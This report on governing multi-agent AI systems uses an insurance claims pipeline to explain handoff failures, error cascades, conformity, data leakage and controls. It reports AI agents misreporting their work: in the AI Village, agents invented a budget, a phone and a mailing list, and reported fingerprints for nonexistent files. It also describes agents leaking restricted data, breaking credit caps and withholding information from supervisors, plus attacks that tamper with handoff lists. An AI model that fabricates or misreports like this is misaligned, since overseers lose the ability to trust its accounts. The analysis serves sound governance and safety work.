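# Governance of multi-agent AI systems: coordination, error correction, accountability and automated compliance monitoring

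## What changes when several AI agents act together?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents, at least one of which can affect what another knows or does. An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool (for example, to query a database, send an email or make a payment), observe the result and repeat. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* explains that an agent responds to the outcomes of its own actions, while a chatbot answers and waits.

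Governing a multi-agent system means deciding what the agents may do, who monitors them, how to undo their mistakes and who is accountable for the results. Most work on agent safety has dealt with one agent at a time. But a group of agents can fail even when each agent passes its own tests (Gradient Institute, 2025).

### A claims pipeline

A home insurer might use several AI agents to handle claims. Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and she sends in a claim form, some photographs and a plumber's invoice. An intake agent extracts the facts from these, a coverage agent compares them with her policy, and an assessment agent works out what the damage should cost. A payment agent pays anything up to $5,000 and refers larger sums to a member of staff. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

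A handoff occurs when one agent passes work or information to another. The orchestrator delegates when it gives the payment agent a job and the authority to spend money on it. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, which here is the insurer. The insurer is also the deploying organisation, because it puts the agents to work and sets their permissions.

Now suppose the plumber's invoice for $4,200 covers both the burst pipe and some older work on the bathroom. The intake agent writes, accurately, "plumbing invoice, $4,200, includes earlier job". The assessment agent treats the whole sum as flood damage and judges it plausible. The payment agent pays because the approved figure is under its limit. The error arose when the intake agent passed the claim to the assessment agent. Tests of the intake and payment agents would show no fault, and the assessment agent might well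 price a clearly described claim correctly.

### Risks, failures and four types of control

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk factors from failure modes, which helps describe cases like this one. Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely. Free-text handoffs are one, and the insurer could use them for years without incident. A failure mode is a specific way the system can go wrong, such as one agent misreading another's message and acting on it.

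Controls come in four types. A preventive control acts before the failure. For example, the insurer could replace free text with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues describe a claims agent that passes on a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents. Adding a required field for "amount due to this incident" would have stopped the flood claim until somebody filled it in. A recovery control detects a failure under way and limits the damage. Examples include a one-day hold on payments and a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier recorded state. Assurance checks whether the other controls work. The insurer might slip known-bad claims into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Foundational controls, such as logs and a distinct identity for every agent, are the infrastructure the other controls depend on.

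These labels describe what a control does in a given case. Reid and colleagues list linking each agent's identity to an accountable owner as preventive against one failure and foundational against another. They don't prescribe a set of controls. The choice depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a claims pipeline for broken windows may need far fewer controls than one for house fires.

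### The same pipeline in three settings

The controls the insurer can use depend on who else's agents are involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

In the singular setting, one organisation governs every agent. The pipeline described so far fits this setting, even if the insurer rents the underlying model, because this classification treats a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

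In the federated setting, several organisations share agreed rules. Say the insurer joins a claims platform on which repair firms' agents submit quotes and book jobs. Everyone signs the same terms and uses the same messaging and identity systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's summary of the report, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two countries' regulators work within a common framework. But the insurer can no longer inspect every agent, and a repair firm's agent works for a business that profits from a higher quote. The firms may also interpret the same fixed field differently, with "authorised" meaning "cleared for payment" to one and "cleared to start work" to the other. Two divisions of one insurer with different interests can be in the same position.

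In the open setting, the agents have no common authority over them. The customer tells her personal agent to file the claim through the insurer's public website and to argue about the settlement. The insurer has no agreement with whoever built that agent, and may not know that it is dealing with software.

| What the insurer wants to do | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the form and meaning of handoffs | Sets both | Platform enforces the form; the agreement defines the terms | Can reject malformed input, but cannot bind the sender to a meaning |
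| Know whose agent it is dealing with | Keeps its own register | Relies on a shared identity system | Knows only if the sender has adopted a compatible voluntary standard |
| Reconstruct what happened | Reads every log | Needs other firms' signed records | Has its own half of the record |
| Test the whole system | Runs it in a sandbox | Needs joint tests, or simulates the other firms' agents | Tests its own agents against simulated attackers |
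| Undo a commitment to another party's agent | Does not arise, as every agent is its own | Uses a cooling-off period or dispute process | Depends on cooperation or the law |
| Stop the agents | Stops all of them | Stops its own; the platform may suspend others | Stops its own |

In every column, the insurer controls its own agents' permissions, spending limits and points of human approval. In the open setting, it may control little else. Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate there. The first is to give agents few tools and narrow goals, and to treat anything a stranger submits as untrusted. They list claims processing among the tasks this suits. The second is to give agents a broader remit and have them deal with peers that follow the same voluntary standards. This requires public identity registers and reputation systems, which Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature.

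An organisation's setting depends partly on who uses its systems. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there, but an insurer that built its web form for people changes setting when a customer sends an agent to fill it in. Reid and colleagues warn about this case and add that a separate entrance for agents would not solve it, because an undeclared agent can use the human one. An insurer that classified its pipeline at launch would therefore need to check the classification again later.

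### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues single out four practices that interaction makes harder. An insurer with one agent needs all of them already.

Attribution means establishing which agents caused an outcome and which principals they acted for. With a single agent, this is mostly record-keeping. After the flood claim, an investigator has to reconstruct the chain of events from several agents' separate working contexts. In other cases there may be no decisive error, because the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable.

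Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. The payment agent takes its instructions from other software, and language models tend to accept incoming requests as legitimate. If agents can start other agents, the insurer must also ensure that the new agents get only part of their parent's authority and stop when the parent stops.

Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible and understandable enough for the people responsible to step in. Each added agent produces more actions and messages to review. The reasons for a decision are also scattered across the agents, so a reviewer who reads every log may still struggle to explain why, for example, an insurance claim was paid.

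Evaluation means checking whether the system is fit for purpose, before launch and for as long as it runs. The insurer has to run the whole pipeline for many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. This is expensive because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and because two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so testers have to repeat each run.

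### Does this need new governance?

Companies have always had to coordinate fallible staff. They limit what each role may do, keep audit trails, vet their suppliers, and separate duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues argue that organisations should extend these rules to agents rather than reinvent them. In the claims pipeline, for example, the agent that prices a claim should not be able to pay it.

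In its summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that none of the failure modes in the report is entirely new, but a few paragraphs later it describes "entirely new types of failure". The most sensible way to reconcile these claims is that most of the failures have human precedents, such as misread memos, rumours and price-fixing rings, but some of the usual safeguards depend on facts about people that are not true of agents.

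Referring doubtful cases to a supervisor works when cases arrive at a human pace, but agents could repeat an error across hundreds of payments before the supervisor opens the first alert. Separation of duties assumes that the second person brings a separate judgement. If the insurer runs its assessment agent and its checking agent on the same model with similar instructions, both may miss the same problem, and every copy made from a flawed specification has the same flaw. Deterrence works on employees because they expect to be around next year and can lose their jobs or be sued. An agent may exist only for the length of one claim, and neither threat applies to it. Reid and colleagues conclude that an identifiable party must answer for each agent.

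It is debatable how new these problems are. Automated systems were acting too fast for their supervisors long before language models. Reid and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, to which algorithmic trading contributed and which briefly erased about $1 trillion from US share values. Stock markets have circuit breakers that automatically pause trading at such moments, and agent platforms could adopt the same idea. Existing safeguards are harder to apply to identical copies of an agent, because so many human checks depend on a second opinion from someone who thinks differently. The case for extending old rules is strong inside a single firm, but open settings are the hardest to govern because nobody has the authority to impose familiar rules there, even though those rules may be good.

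### How common are these systems?

Reid and colleagues consulted a small group of people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents (the acknowledgements name ten), and they call the result a snapshot as of mid-2026. They found two main patterns. Companies used agents internally for work that staff or software could check, such as coding and research. In customer-facing work, they used tightly restricted agents to process documents or answer queries. Deliberate coordination between agents was "rare" except in coding, where commercial tools already start several worker agents under an orchestrator. Some customer-facing systems did pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but these were less ambitious than the flood-claim pipeline. Often only one agent was active at a time and the specialist received the full context with the query, which left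 little room for misunderstanding.

Earlier data in *Measuring Agents in Production* are consistent with this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with predefined steps. One such workflow, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 92.5% served people rather than other software. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own networks, so these figures are not reliable estimates for industry as a whole.

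The best evidence against calling multi-agent systems "rare" comes from KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), a survey of 204 leaders at US organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The share orchestrating multiple agents across workflows doubled in one quarter, from 9% to 18%. But KPMG collected the answers in April and May, so they are no more recent than the consultations. Elsewhere, KPMG (2026) also describes orchestration broadly, as the ability to run AI as one coordinated system across the enterprise, which a company might claim even if its agents never exchange messages. TechInformed reported that in KPMG's global survey from early 2026, 17% of organisations were developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% had reached orchestration across workflows.

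Surveys published since mid-2026 show that companies are using more agents, but not that they are connecting them. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Among the large organisations, 31% were scaling coding agents, which probably means more multi-agent systems, given how coding tools work. A VentureBeat survey found that 21% of companies could not halt an agent's runaway spending in real time, and that the median company used three orchestration platforms at once (Plumb, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, 2026). Using three platforms does not necessarily mean that agents on different platforms interact.

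The latest figures suggest that organisations are more cautious about giving agents autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compared two further VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% either allowed agents to make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a large drop in a month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

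So the finding from the consultations still looks roughly right for deliberate links between business functions, though the KPMG figures suggest that large US companies are somewhat further along. None of these surveys counts accidental links. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different employees can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and that consumers' agents have begun to use customer services.

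## How do groups of agents fail when they share a goal?

Every agent in the claims pipeline works for the insurer, and none gains from a wrong payment. When agents that share a goal fail together, the cause is usually in the information they exchange. An agent can leave a detail out of a message or build on another agent's mistake. Agents can also persuade each other of a wrong answer, save an invented fact to the shared files, or include one customer's data in a reply to another customer.

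### Meaning lost in handoffs

Agents can miscommunicate without saying anything false when the sender leaves out a detail and the receiver assumes whatever is usually true instead of asking. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent, but without a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that anyone travelling is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

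Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how meaning changes as agents pass information to one another. They built small simulated companies, gave ten language models the same jobs in them, and recorded every message. One job involved a discount that the pricing committee had not approved. In the run they describe, a finance manager had said only that they were personally inclined to support 18%. Agents then summarised the meeting, updated the customer database, prepared a forecast and wrote to the customer.

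Of the 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how firm the information was, but only 3 got the decision wrong. In the customer database, 43 of 150 entries got the decision wrong, and 38 of the 150 final emails misinformed the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first agent probably dropped the hedge, and a later agent, reading a note without one, then recorded a decision that nobody had made.

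Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, counted failures of this and other kinds in 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven software frameworks. One framework was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Expert annotators read about 150 traces and refined their definitions of the failures until they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then labelled the full set. The resulting list, known as MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories.

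| Category | Share of labelled failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (under 1%) |
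| Task verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying partly or not at all (8.2%), finishing too early (6.2%) |

About a third of the failures arose between agents. The largest group of these, in which an agent acts against its stated reasoning, does extra damage in a team because other agents plan around what that agent has announced. Many of the system design failures could happen to an agent working alone, so the taxonomy covers more than interaction. It also reflects systems in which the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Cemri and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares may differ today.

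### How errors compound

Suppose an insurance claim goes through ten handoffs, each of which preserves the meaning 98% of the time. If the failures are independent and no agent corrects them, the chance that all ten succeed is about 82% (0.98^10). Nearly one claim in five goes wrong, even though each handoff looks reliable on its own. With twenty handoffs, the chance of success falls to 67%. For all ten handoffs to succeed 95% of the time, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

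Agents' errors are rarely independent, because a claim that confuses one agent tends to confuse others. *CLASHarness*, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows how strongly failures can be correlated. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on 10.8% of the tasks, but it did so on 25.2% (*CLASHarness*, 2026).

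When ten handoffs are each 98% reliable and their failures are independent, as the usual calculation assumes, 18% of claims go wrong. This is close to the worst case of 20%, which occurs when no two failures fall on the same claim. If failures cluster on the same claims, fewer claims go wrong, down to 2% when every handoff fails on the same ones.

The number of errors that survive also depends on how many later agents correct. If they repaired half of the errors in the example, about 90% of claims would come through intact. In the discount experiment, Ma and colleagues found that later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which false information appeared along the way.

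A cascade happens when later agents don't catch the error and build on it. The error also becomes harder to see as it passes from agent to agent. By the time the flood claim reaches the payment agent, for example, the plumber's invoice has become an approved figure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent read 100 traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection and found a similar pattern, in which later agents treated an early error or doubt as an established fact or a completed step.

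*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often later agents repair a mistake and how often they make things worse. Three agents worked in turn on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the problem with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Every agent had to commit to an answer, so Barrak could see where a right answer turned wrong or a wrong one turned right. The study used eight combinations of three models.

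Barrak found that errors by the first agent, the planner, were the best predictor of a failed run. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o got 40% of its plans wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7% wrong.

Later agents seem to fix a larger share of earlier errors than the "small fraction" Reid and colleagues infer from Barrak's study. Barrak's repair rates for these agents run from 1.3% to 10%, but they seem to be shares of all cases, including the many with nothing to repair. GPT-4o, as planner, got 213 of 526 AGIEval answers wrong, while the final accuracy figures for those pipelines imply only 84 wrong answers at the end. The executor and critic must therefore have fixed at least 129 of the 213, or about 60%.

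Later agents can also introduce errors into correct work. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 99%. When its answers went through a Claude model and then GPT-4o in a simple pipeline, the score dropped to 72%. With structured handoffs and a record of each step, the same three models in the same order scored 99% again. These answers were easy to review because each question had at most five possible answers. In a claims pipeline, a wrong figure may look as plausible as the right one, so reviewers could correct a smaller share of errors.

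### When agreement is the problem

An insurer worried about cascades might ask several agents to discuss each difficult claim. If the agents share a model, they also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Discussion can also make them conform. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can lead agents to shift towards the others' views. Each agent that shifts makes the majority look stronger to those that haven't.

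Reid and colleagues cite two sets of experiments on conformity among agents. Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity across a range of frontier models. Zhu and colleagues found that whether an agent conforms is strongly related to how confident it was in its first answer.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such discussions go wrong. The study ran 7,300 tasks, mostly exam-style questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields, and examined the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. In the first round, agents made individual reasoning mistakes. In the second, when they first saw each other's answers, those mistakes became less common and premature agreement became more common. Most failures in later rounds were failures to correct what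 the group had already settled on.

Across all tasks, a wrong initial majority stayed wrong in 41% of runs and recovered in 21%. A correct minority lost the argument in 13.5% of runs and won it in 5.8%. On ethics questions, a correct minority lost in 29% and won in 2%.

Pitre and colleagues also report that 95% of the failed debates contained a failure of recovery or correction, but this is nearly true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has not recovered. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of the successful debates, 91% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both groups. But the agents stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A count of failure modes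 such as Cemri and colleagues' can therefore show which errors are common without showing which ones cause the task to fail.

Agents may defer to rank as well as to numbers. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulated companies, an agent reviewed an incident that had an internal cause, but the person reporting it blamed an outside vendor. The published report blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. In the vice-president's case, the reviewer also opened fewer of the records that would have settled the matter. A follow-up suggested that power over the reviewer mattered and the title alone didn't, but its 48 runs were too few to be sure.

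Pitre and colleagues tested whether team structure can prevent this by comparing teams that differed in one respect and worked on the same questions. Going from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors but more often silenced minorities that had the right answer, and the overall failure rate did not change significantly. A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers but did not make them more accurate. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Teams built on a single model had fewer communication failures than teams that mixed models, but they failed more often to correct mistakes.

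Access to evidence made the largest difference. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions that require several sources fell from 75% to 36%.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which differently structured teams failed in different ways. Where agents criticised each other's views, a minority with the correct view gave in. In a sequential pipeline, later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a team designed to reach consensus, the agents anchored on the midpoint between their positions. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit Pitre and colleagues' conclusion that a team's structure affects how it fails more than whether it fails. That conclusion is based on debates between open-weight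 models, some of them small, and may not apply to long office tasks.

### The list of 93 contacts

Agents' shared understanding can also drift without any decision, whereas a false consensus forms around a particular question. Suppose the insurer intends "verified" to describe claims that somebody has checked against the policy. The assessment agents start to mark claims "verified" once all the documents are in, and the payment agents learn to pay "verified" claims quickly. The agents all understand each other, but they no longer use the word as the insurer intended.

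Facts can drift in the same way. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. Each agent has its own computer, email account and long-term memory, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025 the agents took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. The four agents that saw it through were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

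o3 was mainly responsible for finding a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, it made up a budget, a phone and then a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. Anyone who searched for the list would now find that file.

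All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, even though visitors repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with an AI-written summary that may contain errors, o3 even reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's attempt also included three venues it had contacted, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets.

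The agents had a related false belief that their signup form had lost some responses. An organiser told them that one of them had probably hallucinated this, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". They eventually accepted that the list had never existed. The event went ahead on June 18 with 23 guests.

The invention lasted because it kept changing form. It began as a remark in o3's instructions, then became a file name and an entry in several agents' memories. These looked like separate pieces of evidence to an agent that came across them later. Long-term memory makes this worse. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents in the Village can often catch a mistake within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given.

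Using models from three companies didn't protect the group. Reid and colleagues note that the usual tests of conformity measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not how hard the belief is to dislodge afterwards, which was the bigger problem here. Not everything spreads, though. Gemini emailed one of its pictures to all the other agents, and they ignored it. AI Digest wrote that it was still exploring why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't.

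### Data that reaches the wrong person

Cooperating agents can also give accurate information to someone who shouldn't have it, as well as spreading false information as the Village agents did. Suppose the burst pipe damaged two flats, and one agent handles both neighbours' claims in the same context. If one neighbour asks why her settlement is so low, the agent may try to help by comparing it with the other's. Developers mostly train language models on conversations with one user, so the agent can't reliably track who is allowed to know what.

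Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising multi-party meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that models become considerably worse at withholding information as an interaction gets longer, so short tests may understate the risk.

Groups of agents can also fail when one agent hands information to another. An agent that receives a free-text summary cannot tell which parts the sender meant to pass on and which it should have removed. Ma and colleagues tested a version of this in which a person asks one agent for information, and that agent passes the request to a specialist with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person received information they had no right to see.

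The specialist had a channel for checking what the requester was allowed to know, but never used it for that in the 90 runs. The agent in the middle forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. In the 30 runs about personnel records, pay never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21, as did information about who was on a watch list or improvement plan. The models may recognise salaries as confidential more readily than other personnel data, in which case a test that used only salaries would have found no problem.

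### Why testing each agent misses these failures

A single-agent test checks whether the agent's output is right for its input, so each agent in the flood claim could pass. The tester writes those inputs and will tend to write clear ones. In operation, the assessment agent gets its inputs from the intake agent, which may leave out information.

Some rules apply only to what agents do together, so testing one agent can't show whether the group follows them. Ma and colleagues simulated a company in which five service agents, working in areas such as support and billing, could each give an unhappy customer credit up to a limit. The company also capped the total credit for each customer. The agents broke this cap in 47 of 60 runs. Each credit could still be within the limit of the agent that gave it, so a test that checked only those limits could find nothing wrong.

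Other failures become visible only over time. The first message about the 93 contacts was an ordinary hallucination, and a tester who saw only that exchange would have recorded a minor error by o3. The four lost days resulted from what the other agents did next. A conventional test based on a single question and answer cannot detect this kind of failure.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the agents together in a sandbox that starts small and becomes more realistic. They also suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as a corrupted intermediate result or a contradictory reply from a tool, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them. The insurer could insert a misleading invoice summary between the intake and assessment agents and check whether the system pays out.

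System tests usually produce too many results for people to read, so testers use another language model to judge them. This judge may overlook the same problems as the agents it is assessing. When *MAESTRO* gave several judge models the same final responses and correct answers, they sometimes attributed the same failure to different causes. System tests are therefore better at showing that a pipeline fails than at explaining why.

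### What better models change

More capable models should make fewer of the mistakes that start a cascade, and the evidence suggests they do. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) comes closest to replicating Cemri and colleagues' study on newer models. It applies their taxonomy to a single system running on three models. Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures than Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and diagnosed problems more accurately. Verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. The paper's overall percentages are the same as Cemri and colleagues', so they don't count as a second measurement.

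Consistency is improving more slowly than peak ability. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives single agents three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91% of the general tasks at least once, up from 81% for Opus 4.6, but it solved only 75% on all three attempts, up from 71%. The 75% figure matters more for a pipeline that processes thousands of claims, and at that level even a short chain would fail often.

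Failures of interaction seem more persistent. Pitre and colleagues found no significant difference in premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections between the models they compared, although these were open-weight models well behind the frontier. Ma and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In four of their five simulated companies, all ten models produced the failure at least once. In the fifth, where the vice-president blamed the vendor, six did. No model was the safest in all five companies, and a model's rank in one was a poor guide to its rank in another. Chance could explain part of this variation, since some companies had as few as six runs per model.

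More careful models might avoid some of these failures. The service agents were able to look up earlier payments before granting credit, but did so less often when under pressure to meet performance targets. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see. False consensus between copies of one model is harder to remove through training, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but its copies will still tend to share the ones that remain.

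For now, changing the system appears to be the more dependable fix. Ma and colleagues kept the same model and changed the workflow around it, for example by passing the requester's permissions along with the request. The targeted failures then occurred in 3 of 100 new runs. Before the changes, failure rates in the five companies ranged from 20% to 78%, though those rates were averages over ten models and the repairs were tested on one. All three failures were in the discount workflow, where agents still misreported the status of the deal.

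## What rules should govern handoffs and delegated authority inside one organisation?

An organisation that governs all its agents can change the workflow around them, as Ma and colleagues did, provided it writes the changes as checkable rules. For example, a program can reject a booking request that lacks a departure airport, but it cannot tell whether agents have "communicated clearly". Some rules cover what agents pass to each other, and others cover the authority an agent needs before it acts.

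### Forms instead of free text

The agent that booked the contractor's flight to Sydney guessed the details that the chatbot's request left out. Reid and colleagues also describe a version with a structured handoff, in which the chatbot must fill in a form with fields for departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The contractor never mentioned a departure airport or cabin class, so the booking agent finds those fields empty, stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

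Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments a company can make. The experimental evidence is less clear. Barrak's pipeline regained its accuracy with structured handoffs, but it also started recording each step at the same time, so the handoff structure may not account for all of the improvement.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested the form of a handoff separately from the checking of it. In 48 invented office tasks, such as approving spending, only the orchestrator saw the request, and it had to pass two mandatory requirements on to the other agents. In the "checked list" version, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a condition that software could test. Code discarded any entry whose quotation was not in the request, then tested the final decision against the remaining entries. A decision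 that failed could be repaired once. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with no attack on the system.

| Handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Form | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Form, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Checked list | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Checked list (signed), with the researchers' own correct entries | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

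The form alone made little difference. Checking prevented most of the bad decisions, but mainly by turning them into refusals, and the checked list used about 22% more tokens than the form. gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, broke a requirement in only 2.8% of runs with the plain form, and it completed far fewer tasks correctly with the checked list. Such checks therefore seem most useful when a model often drops requirements.

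A form also doesn't show whether an entry is a fact or a guess. If the chatbot enters "Melbourne" because most staff live there, the booking goes ahead because no field is empty. The company could require a source for each entry, such as the contractor's own words or a personnel record, much as Chen and colleagues' code required a quotation.

### Restrictions and separate data

A summary passed to another agent can keep every fact but lose the rules about who may see them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarise workplace conversations that contained restrictions, for example that a coordinator should not hear about someone's appointment with an immigration lawyer. When summaries were limited to 25 words, the three main models dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts that the next agent needed. *When "Must" Becomes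 "Maybe"* (2026) reports that restrictions can weaken even when the summary follows a fixed schema.

Vague wording offered little protection. When the handoff said "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the private fact in 35 of 48 outputs, compared with 2 of 48 when the handoff said not to disclose it. Adding a field that listed who was allowed to see each fact reduced the leaks to zero for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. But the researchers had filled in that field correctly, and when they reversed its entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs. A company that adopts such a field therefore needs a reliable way to fill it in.

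It is safer not to give an agent the private fact at all. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each principal, so that an agent handling one neighbour's claim never sees the other's. If an agent has to write a message that includes private data, they recommend that it use placeholders and that trusted software check the agent's permission before inserting the real values. However, an agent confined to one claim cannot notice that both neighbours have submitted the same plumber's invoice. Reid and colleagues do not test these measures.

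### Roles, questions and the origin of files

Reid and colleagues also advise companies to state each agent's role for each task, so that the agent drifts less during long jobs. This advice is engineering judgement. In the nearest experiment, Pitre and colleagues' study of debates, explicit roles had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues found that relabelling the same restrictions from "context" to "instructions" did not reliably help preserve them when the text was summarised. A role description takes little effort to write, but software can check it only if it lists things like the tools an agent may use and the outputs it must produce, rather than general instructions such as "Be a careful assessor".

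Telling agents to ask when they are unsure has a similar weakness, because an agent first has to notice that something is missing. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agents' errors, describes an agent that found out that a login used a phone number as the username but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept submitting the wrong details and never asked why they failed. A checkable rule would specify when to ask, such as after finding an empty field or after a second failed attempt. Each question takes time to answer, though, and a contractor who has to answer six to get a flight booked might do just as well without an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification but do not measure how well this works.

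Labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on is also untested in their report. In the AI Village, such a label would have shown that Sonnet had created the empty "mailing list" itself. Software can add the creator and time automatically, but the evidence is harder to record, and old files will lack labels.

Even a reliable label proves only where something came from. Chen and colleagues also tested lists with a cryptographic signature, which reveals any later change. When an attacker altered the lists in transit, the system broke requirements in 79% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed lists, although with signed lists it almost always refused to act. A signature doesn't reveal changes made before signing, and a single hostile line added at that stage raised the rate of broken requirements from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 97% with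 gemma-4-12b.

### An identity and a named owner

Suppose three agents handle the contractor's trip. The chatbot takes the request, the booking agent chooses a flight, and a payment agent charges the company card. If all three use one service account, the company cannot tell from the account which of them made a payment.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a unique identity, linked to a named person who answers for its configuration and behaviour. An agent should not share credentials with other agents or borrow its user's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share or that never change.

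In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested credentials that work only for the agent they belong to. A stolen credential worked only when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. These tests support giving each agent a unique identity. Naming an owner for each agent is a management judgement, and its value depends on whether the owner has the time and authority to supervise the agent.

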